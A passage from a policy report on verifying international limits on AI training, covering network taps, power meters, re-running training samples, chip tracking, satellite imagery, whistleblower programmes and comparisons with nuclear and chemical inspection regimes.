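Taps that can send data as well as copy it might allow a different check. The verifier could nearly fill a cluster's memory with random data and then ask for the data back. If the cluster returned all of it, its memory would have had little room for an undeclared model. The cluster could do little useful work during the check, so the verifier could only do this occasionally.

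Cankaya and colleagues propose putting the taps at the edge of the data centre instead, on every cable to the outside world. Their device would work as follows:

1. Each packet of data has a header with some freely chosen numbers, in which a developer could hide messages. The device replaces them with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly, so that neither can choose them. It also changes the timing of the packets, which could carry messages too.
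2. The device calculates a hash of the packet's contents and sends it to the verifier through an optical fibre.
3. A passive splitter, which divides the light in the fibre, gives the developer a copy of the same signal. The developer calculates the hash for itself and confirms that the verifier received nothing else.
4. The developer stores the original data.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes. The developer has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where machines replay the declared work to see whether it produces the same data.

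With this design, neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Both have to trust the splitters, which contain no computing parts and are much easier to inspect than a chip. The verifier sees only hashes until it asks for a replay, and even then the facility can keep the data private.

The design is meant to stop the results of a hidden training run from leaving unnoticed through the cables, but it does not prevent the run itself. It assumes that guards or cameras prevent anyone from carrying the results out of the building. The developer would also have to store a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues note that chatbot services often add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token (a word or part of a word). A data centre that sent out a million tokens a second this way would need to keep about 17 terabytes a day.

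Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

A more ambitious family of designs, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), would put the checks next to each chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes an AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. This processor could prove that the chip stayed within agreed limits without revealing what the chip computed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers versions built into new chips and versions added to existing ones. One option reuses the network interface controller, the part that connects a server to the network.

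In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one type of flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Funders gave $4.1 million for research on FlexHEGs that year, a small sum for hardware meant to withstand attacks by states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that the devices are technically challenging to build and that the original vision had feasibility problems.

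### Power meters and other analog sensors

Analog sensors measure physical effects of computing, such as current, heat or radio emissions. They do not rely on the developer's software, and a technician can clamp some of them onto an existing cable. They have to be at the data centre, because a site's electricity use is not distinctive enough to identify it from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and notes that the size of the load alone does not identify it as an AI facility.

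Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a sensor on a single Nvidia H200 chip, recording 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, served a small language model or trained one. Earlier researchers had given a detector examples of both training and other work. It classified about 97% of cases correctly in one study and 98% in another, but did much worse on some disguises it had not seen, catching as few as 43%. Kimpson instead gave his detector only recordings of the declared work (serving and idling), and it flagged anything that looked different.

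The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor on a day when 188 complete episodes of training were hidden among declared work. It detected all of them after a median delay of 3 seconds and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate, one every 8.8 hours, is good for one chip, but a data centre with 10,000 such chips would send the verifier about 27,000 false alarms a day. The verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised one together, since large training runs need many chips. But many chips could also raise false alarms together, for example if a software update changed the sensor readings produced by the declared work.

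The recordings used for comparison are a more serious weakness. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which a verifier would notice immediately. But when the recordings included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. The verifier would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely. It could also occasionally run known training to see whether the monitor reacts, though Kimpson found that this does not expose every fault. He did not test an operator who changed how it disguised training in response to the monitor.

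*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied whether a single power meter for a whole building could be enough to detect AI training. This would be much simpler than putting a sensor on every chip, which would require millions of devices. Large training runs alternate between calculation, which uses a lot of power, and communication, which uses less, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. The researchers wrote a program that tracks this cycle even as it speeds up and slows down.

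On simulated data, their program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best of the eight disguises they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the program still caught at least 87% of these runs over a day. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to get the same result. The evidence is weaker than Kimpson's because none of it comes from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm. It does suggest that a cheap meter could make some kinds of cheating require much more computing.

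### Re-running samples on trusted machines

Sensors can show that a chip was training a model, but not that it was training the declared one. The verifier could check that by repeating parts of the training. During a training run, the developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals and send the verifier a hash of each copy, along with hashes of the data and code. The verifier would later choose random segments between copies. For each segment, it would load the copy from the start, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matched the copy from the end.

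The developer must commit to its whole account before the verifier chooses, because otherwise it could do only the chosen segments honestly. If the verifier picks each segment with probability *q*, the chance that it picks at least one of *k* false segments is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If the verifier re-runs a random 1% of segments, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one of 100 false segments, and a 95% chance of finding at least one of 300. A single false segment would go undetected 99% of the time. If 10,000 chips did the original work, 100 similar chips could re-run 1% of it in the same time.

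The number of checks can stay the same as the amount of work grows. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1% of the records are false, whether there are a million records or a billion. A developer that falsified only one record in a billion would almost certainly go undetected, but it could not hide much work that way.

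A match does not quite prove that the training took place, because a developer might construct a false history that passes the test. Baker and colleagues therefore separate two requirements. The first is that the declared work produces the claimed result, and the second is that nobody can produce such a declaration without doing the work. Random re-running tests only the first. To prevent fabrication, the verifier would need extra tests of the data, code and intermediate copies, and researchers do not yet know which tests would be sufficient.

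The checks could take place on a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that both sides help to secure. The verifier would supply and guard the machines to ensure that the result was genuine. To ensure that the verifier received only that result, the developer would control the area around the machines, block radio signals, search people as they left and limit how much information came out.

The verifier may want to use the same type of chip as the developer, since the developer's software will run on it without changes. If the verifier distrusts that chip, it could have the developer convert some of the code to run on another type and check whether the results roughly agree. It could also imitate the chip in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this can take about 10,000 times as much computing, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

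*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes re-running logged blocks of training and inference inside a secure enclave. The records must match their hashes exactly, but the re-run results can differ slightly from the recorded ones to allow for rounding. A wider tolerance could give a dishonest developer more room to alter the work, and an international verifier would still need to trust the enclave.

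### Accounting for all the computing

A developer could pass every re-run and still train a second model it never declared. Compute accounting is meant to catch this. The verifier estimates how much work the chips did in total, then checks that the declared jobs add up to roughly that amount.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses them at 40% of that speed for 90 days. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so the chips perform

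10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

If the verifier's estimate could be wrong by 10%, about 3 × 10²⁴ operations could go unexplained. Over a year, the total could reach about 1.3 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the 10²⁵ training operations above which European law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities.

To keep the unexplained work below 10²⁵ operations a year, the verifier would need an error below about 8%, or below 0.8% for 100,000 chips. An error that is tolerable for today's smaller clusters could be far too large for the biggest ones. Developers also need less computing over time to reach a given level of ability, so the same amount of unexplained work becomes more dangerous. Baker and colleagues conclude that external devices are probably best suited to the early stages of a regime, when a small amount of undeclared computing matters less.

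Much of the error comes from uncertainty about efficiency. If a developer says a job ran at 40% of the chips' top speed, the verifier needs to know whether it could have run at 44%, because the difference would leave enough spare capacity for a second job a tenth as large. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier build its own model of how fast each declared job should run and how much power it should use.

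Power is a poor measure of the amount of work, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. An operation on short numbers uses less energy than one on long numbers, and even in the same number format some data takes about twice as much energy to process as other data. The meter records only the total. The researchers derived a limit on how much hidden work a given reading could conceal:

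hidden operations ≤ [*D* × (*e*ₘₐₓ − *e*ₘᵢₙ) + *U*] / *h*

Here *D* is the number of declared operations, *e*ₘₐₓ and *e*ₘᵢₙ are the most and least energy a declared operation could use, *U* is the uncertainty about energy used for things other than calculation, and *h* is the least energy a hidden operation could use. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the measured values of *e*ₘₐₓ, *e*ₘᵢₙ and *h* were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules. Each declared operation could therefore mask about two hidden ones, if the chip had time to perform them.

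In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. (This can exceed 1 because the chip performs operations on shorter numbers faster.) That is a theoretical limit. In an actual test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 times the chip's capacity, which is still far above the 10% error in the example.

The limit drops if the verifier knows more. Re-running declared work would reduce it from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if the verifier also knew the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can currently establish from outside. The limit would fall further, to 0.059, if the hidden work also resembled two realistic AI calculations that the researchers measured and the chip's idle power stayed within a narrower range. If all these conditions held and the chip ran at 40% of its top speed, the researchers' formula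 would give hidden work of about 12% of the declared work. The 10% error in the example is therefore optimistic for a power meter, even under these favorable conditions.

These figures come from one model of chip, and the researchers used its built-in energy counter instead of an external meter. The researchers also leave unresolved how to extend the limit to a building full of chips. A verifier might do better by combining power with other measurements, such as clock speed, which an antenna might pick up.

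### Pilots and the cost to honest users

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published by the hardware firm Amodo in 2026, describes two projects that are building or testing some of this equipment. Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo's account gives no figures for how much either system slows the chips.

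The nearest measured figures come from *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which tested continuous attestation of AI agents on supercomputers and found a slowdown of less than 5% in 14 of 16 configurations. Jobs dominated by calculation slowed by 0.33%, and those that often read and wrote data slowed by 3.87%. The lower figure is encouraging for training, which involves a great deal of calculation, but the system monitored the agents' behaviour and did not try to prove how a model was trained.

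The most common practical objection to verification is that it would slow everyone down. Exact re-running requires every part of a developer's software to give the same result twice, including the mathematical libraries, communication between chips and data loading. One unpredictable component would prevent a match, and a routine update could introduce one. The developer would have to freeze its software or retest it after each change, and might have to give up some of the fastest methods. If this slowed a cluster of 10,000 chips by 10%, the owner would lose the work of 1,000 chips, worth $30 million at $30,000 each.

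This burden would fall on honest and dishonest users alike, giving both a reason to move their work to unmonitored chips. The regime's records could then be excellent but cover mainly the least important computing.

A verifier could start with inference, where each answer is a short calculation from fixed weights and is easier to repeat than months of training. It could accept small numerical differences, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* proposes. It could also rely more on sensors, which don't use the chips' computing power. Developers also have their own reasons to want repeatable results, since errors are easier to find when a program behaves the same way every time.

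The regime that Baker and colleagues describe covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so most users would never fall under it. A large developer could escape it only by finding a large unmonitored cluster. The strength of the objection that work would move elsewhere therefore depends partly on whether the verifier can find chips outside known data centres.

These replies work better for an agreement that allows a large margin of error than for a strict one. Sensors are cheap but imprecise, and wider tolerances leave more room to cheat. If the agreement can accept that, the burden on honest users may be small. If it has to detect small amounts of hidden training, exact re-running looks much more attractive, and the objection is serious until someone measures the burden of re-running on a real training run.

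False alarms could add to the cost. If harmless faults regularly caused mismatches, inspectors might also start dismissing them, and a dishonest developer could keep its violations small enough to look like faults. Before relying on a system, the two sides would need to run it on work they know is honest for long enough to learn how often it raises false alarms and why.

### Hardware that can stop work

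The meters and edge taps described above only produce evidence. Other designs would also let hardware block forbidden work. Under offline licensing, for example, a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed permission, which the verifier would grant only after checking the chip's logs. FlexHEGs could enforce limits in a similar way.

Such a lock would still work if someone moved the chip to a secret data centre, because the chip would stop receiving permissions. A meter would not help there, because the verifier would have none at that site. A lock also acts before the harm is done, whereas governments that receive a report must still argue about how to respond.

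But in a trade dispute or a war, a rival that controlled the permissions could shut down a country's AI data centres, along with any hospitals, banks or armed forces that depended on them. A hacker who stole the signing key could do the same. A government could also use the locks within its own territory to decide who was allowed to build AI. A state might therefore reject locks even if it intended to obey every rule.

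Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any action against a chip. This protects against one hostile government, but it could also let a violator's ally block a justified shutdown. They also describe a scheme in which the developer would issue permissions to its own chips, using a few approving chips known to the verifier, and the verifier would watch the communication between them. The verifier would then know which chips were in use but could not switch them off. Someone could still sabotage the approving chips, so the developer would need spares in a secure place.

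Scher and Thiergart favour a limit that nobody can switch on or off remotely. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could exchange enough data to answer customers' requests but not enough to train a large model together efficiently.

A group that produces 100,000 tokens a second and sends each in a 200-byte package needs a connection of 20 megabytes a second. If the groups were training a model with a trillion weights and had to exchange a two-byte update for each weight, one exchange would take about 28 hours over that connection, whereas ordinary training may need an exchange about once a second. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing the developer's code, and the equipment would need only minor changes.

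This limit would weaken if developers learned to train with much less communication. Scher and Thiergart list advances in this kind of training among the main difficulties for verification. The limit would also burden honest developers that wanted to use the whole data centre for permitted training, since someone would have to rewire it and inspectors would have to return.

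## Estimates of how well undeclared computing could be found

Meters, network taps and re-running cover only the chips the verifier knows about. Even if a declared model passes every check, the developer's government could be training a stronger one in a building the verifier does not know about. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a regime cannot find hidden sites, it monitors only the computing its members choose to show.

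The search for undeclared computing would matter most when an agreement starts. If the verifier could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, a state could hide only chips made before the agreement.

### How large a hidden project would be

The size of the sites a verifier has to find depends on what the agreement forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations and compulsory approval for those above 10²². It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. The European threshold mentioned earlier is higher, at 10²⁵ operations.

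The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach these limits if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the rate used in the earlier compute accounting example.

| H100 chips | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 3 days | 29 days |
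| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 8 years |

Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A verifier enforcing that limit would have to consider sites of 1,000 chips or fewer, but one enforcing the European figure could concentrate on sites of several thousand.

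### Records of chip production and sale

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because few companies are involved in making them. TSMC makes most of the chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors at these companies could count new chips with little risk of missing a factory.

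The chips already in use are harder to account for. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China in general. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Further work could probably trace all but roughly a million of these. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since the missing chips are unlikely to be all in one place.

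A verifier can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The large facilities that Epoch AI had identified held only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled public data on more than 500 systems, similarly estimates that it covered 10–20% of existing systems.

Sales records can miss smuggled chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's AI computing and 3% of the world's. The analyst Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk had estimated 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

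Epoch AI based its estimate on indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It assumed that such cases capture about 25% of what smugglers divert, with a range of 10–80%. This rate is a judgement, based partly on estimates of how often authorities catch tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI also assumed that the reports are about 80% accurate, so a verifier who relied on similar evidence should expect some false leads.

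Discovery can also come late, and a site with 10,000 chips could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in a month. American prosecutors accused employees of the server company Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, and said that at least $510 million of them had reached China in April and May 2025. Officials had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the case public.

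Most smuggled chips pass through intermediaries. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that American rules require exporters to trace the final users of their chips, but that enforcement has gaps. Buyers sometimes leave evidence of their purchases. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* concludes from thousands of Chinese army procurement documents that the army is acquiring advanced American chips. An army planning to violate a treaty would presumably stop publishing such documents.

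The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a verified agreement between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in enormous data centres and the rest can be traced through customer records. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could acquire 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

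For 20.2 million chips, that range would be about 20,000 to 280,000. Smugglers had probably brought more than that into China by the end of 2025. Both estimates can be right, because China's government could find and declare most of the smuggled chips if it wanted to comply. In that case, the 98.5% figure depends partly on the cooperation of the state under suspicion. The same caution applies to Rodriguez and Cox's claim that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that states could declare. The group also acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects, and its members disagreed about them.

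Once inspectors have counted the chips, they could install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might also allow remote location checks, in which servers in known places send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another machine answer from the declared location.

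### Satellite and thermal images

Satellites work well for finding large sites that are built openly. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* combines images of cooling equipment with regulatory filings and other data to estimate that one Google site in Nebraska has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and 237 megawatts of power for computing. It also projects the site's growth to 2028, so outsiders can learn about new computing at openly built sites before it is installed.

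The best evidence on smaller sites comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer tested on satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The study was small, and nobody was trying to hide the buildings. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that disguised its cooling equipment might hide even sites of 10 megawatts or more from this method.

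Cooling towers are a useful clue because a 10,000-chip site fits into about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small seldom have cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. That 3% would still produce 30,000 false leads per million small buildings. The verifier would have to look for something more specific, such as a tall array of towers on the ground beside a small building, and confirm it with other evidence.

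An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center used 25 years of satellite images to show that a data centre in Pando, Uruguay, creates a heat island detectable from space. The investigators knew where the building was and had decades of images, so their result is weak evidence of how quickly anyone could find an unknown site.

A state could also put its chips under the sea. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied a cluster of 100,000 H100s that would release 150–200 megawatts of heat into the water. They judge that thermal imaging would probably not detect it except in shallow, calm water. They think microphones might work slightly better, but that it would be hard to identify the source of the noise.

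Building and maintaining an underwater cluster would be harder to conceal. Only 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. The chips would also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely hide a data centre underground or inside an ordinary industrial building.

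### Electricity and money

Data centres use electricity at a nearly constant rate day and night, unlike most offices and shops. Utility records might therefore reveal a hidden site, but other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories have a similar pattern. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, though this probably omits some in China. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, the largest of which draws up to 500 megawatts.

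A verifier could investigate a list of this length but could not do the same for sites of 100 chips, because there are 10,000 to 30,000 known data centres above 0.1 megawatts and millions of ordinary businesses that use about as much electricity.

Electricity records also arrive late. The load appears only when the site is running, and a 10,000-chip site could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run before its first monthly bill. The bigger problem is that the host state could alter the records, if it controls the utility, or supply the site from its own generators.

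Financial records could also reveal undeclared computing, because 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each cost $300 million before the building and power supply. Baker and colleagues suggest that auditors check whether an organisation's cash flows add up and whether its stated activities make sense. For example, an AI company that claimed to spend $1 billion on weather simulations would look suspicious. These checks could expose a company acting alone, but they are much weaker against a government, which could hide $300 million in a large defence budget or forge accounts. Baker and colleagues regard financial audits only as a supplement to other methods.

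### National intelligence

Unlike auditors, intelligence agencies do not need the inspected state's consent. They can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers. In nuclear verification, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. The Institute for Progress recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally.

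It is hard to estimate from public information what size of site an intelligence agency could find, or how quickly. The findings are also hard to share, because a government that reveals how it learned about a site may lose its source. If it keeps the source secret, other countries have to take its word. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country might reasonably rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has reasons to catch the other. This works for detecting violations but less well for settling disputes, because each also has a reason to exaggerate what the other has done.

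More surveillance may also make an agreement harder to keep. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each extra measure of assurance can expose strategically valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Besides chip features and external devices, Baker and colleagues propose three layers of verification that depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. These methods need no new technology, so states could start them quickly, and they could cover hidden sites as well as declared ones.

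In a whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially read some of their employer's claims to the verifier. An engineer might see that the company had declared a cluster idle when she knew it was training a model. Employees would also meet the verifier regularly in person. If everyone had these meetings, attending one would not identify anyone as an informer, and the state could not block the meetings without the verifier noticing. The programme could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. Reports would be private and limited to agreed subjects, so that employees could not use them to pass on unrelated trade secrets.

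Interviews could also catch people who do not intend to reveal anything. An inspector might ask several engineers separately what a cluster did in March and compare their answers. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that colluding staff could prepare a common story, and that nobody knows how often this would work. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse the technology.

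The main gap in both methods is that a verifier can only arrange to meet people it knows about, and it would not know who works at a hidden site. The verifier would have to rely on people who had moved between declared and hidden work, or on staff at chip suppliers, builders and power companies. It could also watch for specialists who leave their jobs and disappear from public view.

Frontier projects have usually involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, including 85 core contributors. Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. These lists probably omit many others who could notice a violation, such as the people who build and maintain data centres. Defeating other checks may also require more accomplices. To plant a weakness in a chip's design, for example, a state would have to get the change past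 several layers of approval at the manufacturer.

If each of *n* people has a chance *q* of revealing the project in a year, and their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

| People who know | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 85 (GPT-4's core contributors) | 8% | 57% |
| 287 (all named GPT-4 contributors) | 25% | 94% |
| 1,254 (Gemini contributors) | 71% | Over 99.9% |

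These values of *q* are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one. The average wait for the first leak also depends on *q*. With 287 people, it would be about four months if *q* is 1% and three and a half years if *q* is 0.1%.

The weak assumption is that people decide independently whether to talk. People in a secret project have the same guards and hear the same threats, so if one is too frightened to speak, the others probably are too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the state's security stops everyone from talking. With 287 people and a *q* of 1% otherwise, the chance of a leak falls from 94% to 47%, and adding people could never raise it above 50%.

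Fear of the state also lowers *q*. An employee who reports a private company may lose their job, and some OpenAI staff became afraid to speak to evaluators after the company dismissed their colleagues. Someone who reports a secret government project may go to prison, and their relatives may suffer too. Rewards are little use to a person who cannot leave the country, and legal protection is little use if the government that promised it is breaking the rules. A state could also choose a small group, vet its members and keep them under surveillance. Baker and colleagues expect AI to make it easier to keep the group small by reducing the number of engineers a project needs, although people would probably still have to run the organisation and build its data centres.

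False reports would be a problem too. If a programme covered 50,000 employees and one in 1,000 made a mistaken or malicious report each year, the verifier would receive 50 false reports. It would need another way to check reports, such as a right to inspect suspected sites at short notice.

### Better algorithms

A verifier that can find today's forbidden projects might miss later ones, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Researchers at RAND estimate that this efficiency improves roughly threefold a year. At that rate, about 2.1 years from now, 1,000 chips could do in a month what now takes 10,000. The site would then be a tenth of the size and have the kind of cooling that Clymer's classifier missed.

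The pace is uncertain. If efficiency only doubled each year, the same reduction would take 3.3 years, and if it improved fivefold, 1.4 years.

Efficiency gains make any fixed threshold weaker over time. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency triples every year, then after three years a legal run at the limit would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today, or 27 times as much. The multiple would be 8 if efficiency doubled every year and 125 if it grew fivefold.

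The parties could lower the threshold to compensate. To forbid the same abilities after three years of threefold annual gains, they would have to reduce it to about 3.7 × 10²² operations, which a site with 100 chips could perform in 11 days. The rule would then apply to many more universities and small companies, and the verifier would have to look for machines that fit in a shipping container.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, but compliance would be difficult to check. Algorithmic insights are much easier to pass on unnoticed than chips. RAND notes that these insights can leak through conversations or visible screens, so a hidden project could benefit from discoveries made at declared sites.

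### Training spread over many sites

A violator could also divide a large project among small sites, though slow connections used to make this impractical. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes a method from Google DeepMind that needs about 100 times less bandwidth. In the earlier example of a data centre with restricted cables, this would shorten one exchange from 28 hours to 17 minutes.

Splitting a project makes each site harder to find but gives the verifier more sites to discover. If a violator used ten sites of 1,000 chips, and the verifier had a 3% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one would be 26%. With 100 sites of 100 chips, the chance of finding at least one would still be 26% if the chance per site fell to 0.3%, but it would be 95% if the chance per site stayed at 3%. Splitting therefore helps the violator only if the chance of finding a site falls faster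 than its size. These figures again assume that the verifier's chance of finding each site is independent of the others, and they would be too high if all the sites used the same successful disguise.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of detection methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. A distributed operation would need more buildings, staff and connections than a single cluster, and discovering one site could lead investigators to the rest.

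A violator might also rent computing from several cloud companies and keep each job below the threshold. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist think that cloud providers could probably detect this. Their approach would help against a dishonest customer, but not against a state that controlled the provider.

### How long dangerous models will need large clusters

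The usual reply to these concerns is that the first models dangerous enough to justify a treaty will come from the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find. Current trends support this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the computing used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year since 2010, faster than the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. If both trends continued, a hidden project with a fixed number of chips would fall behind the leaders by a factor of about four each year, even if it learned all their methods. Rodriguez and Cox report the view that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with declared ones.

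This is reassuring if the danger is that a cheat will overtake everyone else, but less so if a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a biological weapon. The hidden project would still become three times as efficient every year and eventually reach that level. An agreement that stopped the leaders from advancing would also stop them from pulling further ahead of the hidden project.

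If training the first model of this kind takes 100,000 chips one month, threefold annual gains would let a site of 10,000 chips do the same about 2.1 years later, and a site of 1,000 about 4.2 years later. The delays would be 3.3 and 6.6 years with twofold gains, and 1.4 and 2.9 years with fivefold gains. Satellites might therefore remain useful for one to three years after the first dangerous model, and somewhat longer if an agreement slowed research.

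The reply fails sooner if the violator can copy the weights of an existing model and train it further for a forbidden purpose, instead of training one from scratch. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ operations for this additional training, and 100 chips could reach it in 29 days.

A violator could also use fewer chips for longer. For example, 10,000 chips running for ten months can do as much work as 100,000 running for one, but the people involved would have to keep the secret for ten months. If 287 people each had an independent 1% annual chance of talking, the chance of a leak would rise from 21% over one month to 91% over ten. If fear reduced each person's annual chance to 0.1%, the chance of a leak would rise only from 2% to 21%.

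## What earlier inspection regimes show

Governments have been hiding weapons programmes from inspectors for decades. The inspectors' record is some of the best evidence of how a verifier might do against a state that cheats on an AI agreement. The table compares several regimes. Most of its nuclear and missile figures come from *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), and the count of chemical inspections comes from the American Chemical Society. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the number of recent nuclear checks.

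| Regime | Assumption about the inspected party | Where inspectors may go | Record against cheating | Scale or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards, original form | It might divert declared material | Declared nuclear facilities | No known diversion of a bomb's worth; missed secret sites in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria | Visits every 1, 3 or 12 months |
| Nuclear safeguards, strengthened form | It might also have secret sites | Almost anywhere, with limits | Found undeclared work in Iran; few other tests | For both forms, about $150 million (2022) and nearly 3,000 field checks (2025) |
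| Chemical weapons, routine inspection | Its declarations are honest | Declared stocks and plants | Did not prevent Syria's attacks | Over 5,500 from 1997 to mid-2014 |
| Chemical weapons, challenge inspection | It may be hiding something | Any site | Untested | None |
| Biological weapons | It will keep its word | Nowhere | Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme | None |
| American–Soviet and American–Russian missile treaties | It may cheat if it can | Declared missile sites | One alleged serious secret violation, which the United States detected | 10 to 28 inspections a year |
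| American car emissions tests | Its cars behave the same on the road | An official laboratory test | Missed Volkswagen's software for over five years | Road tests that exposed it cost under $100,000 |

### Counting nuclear material

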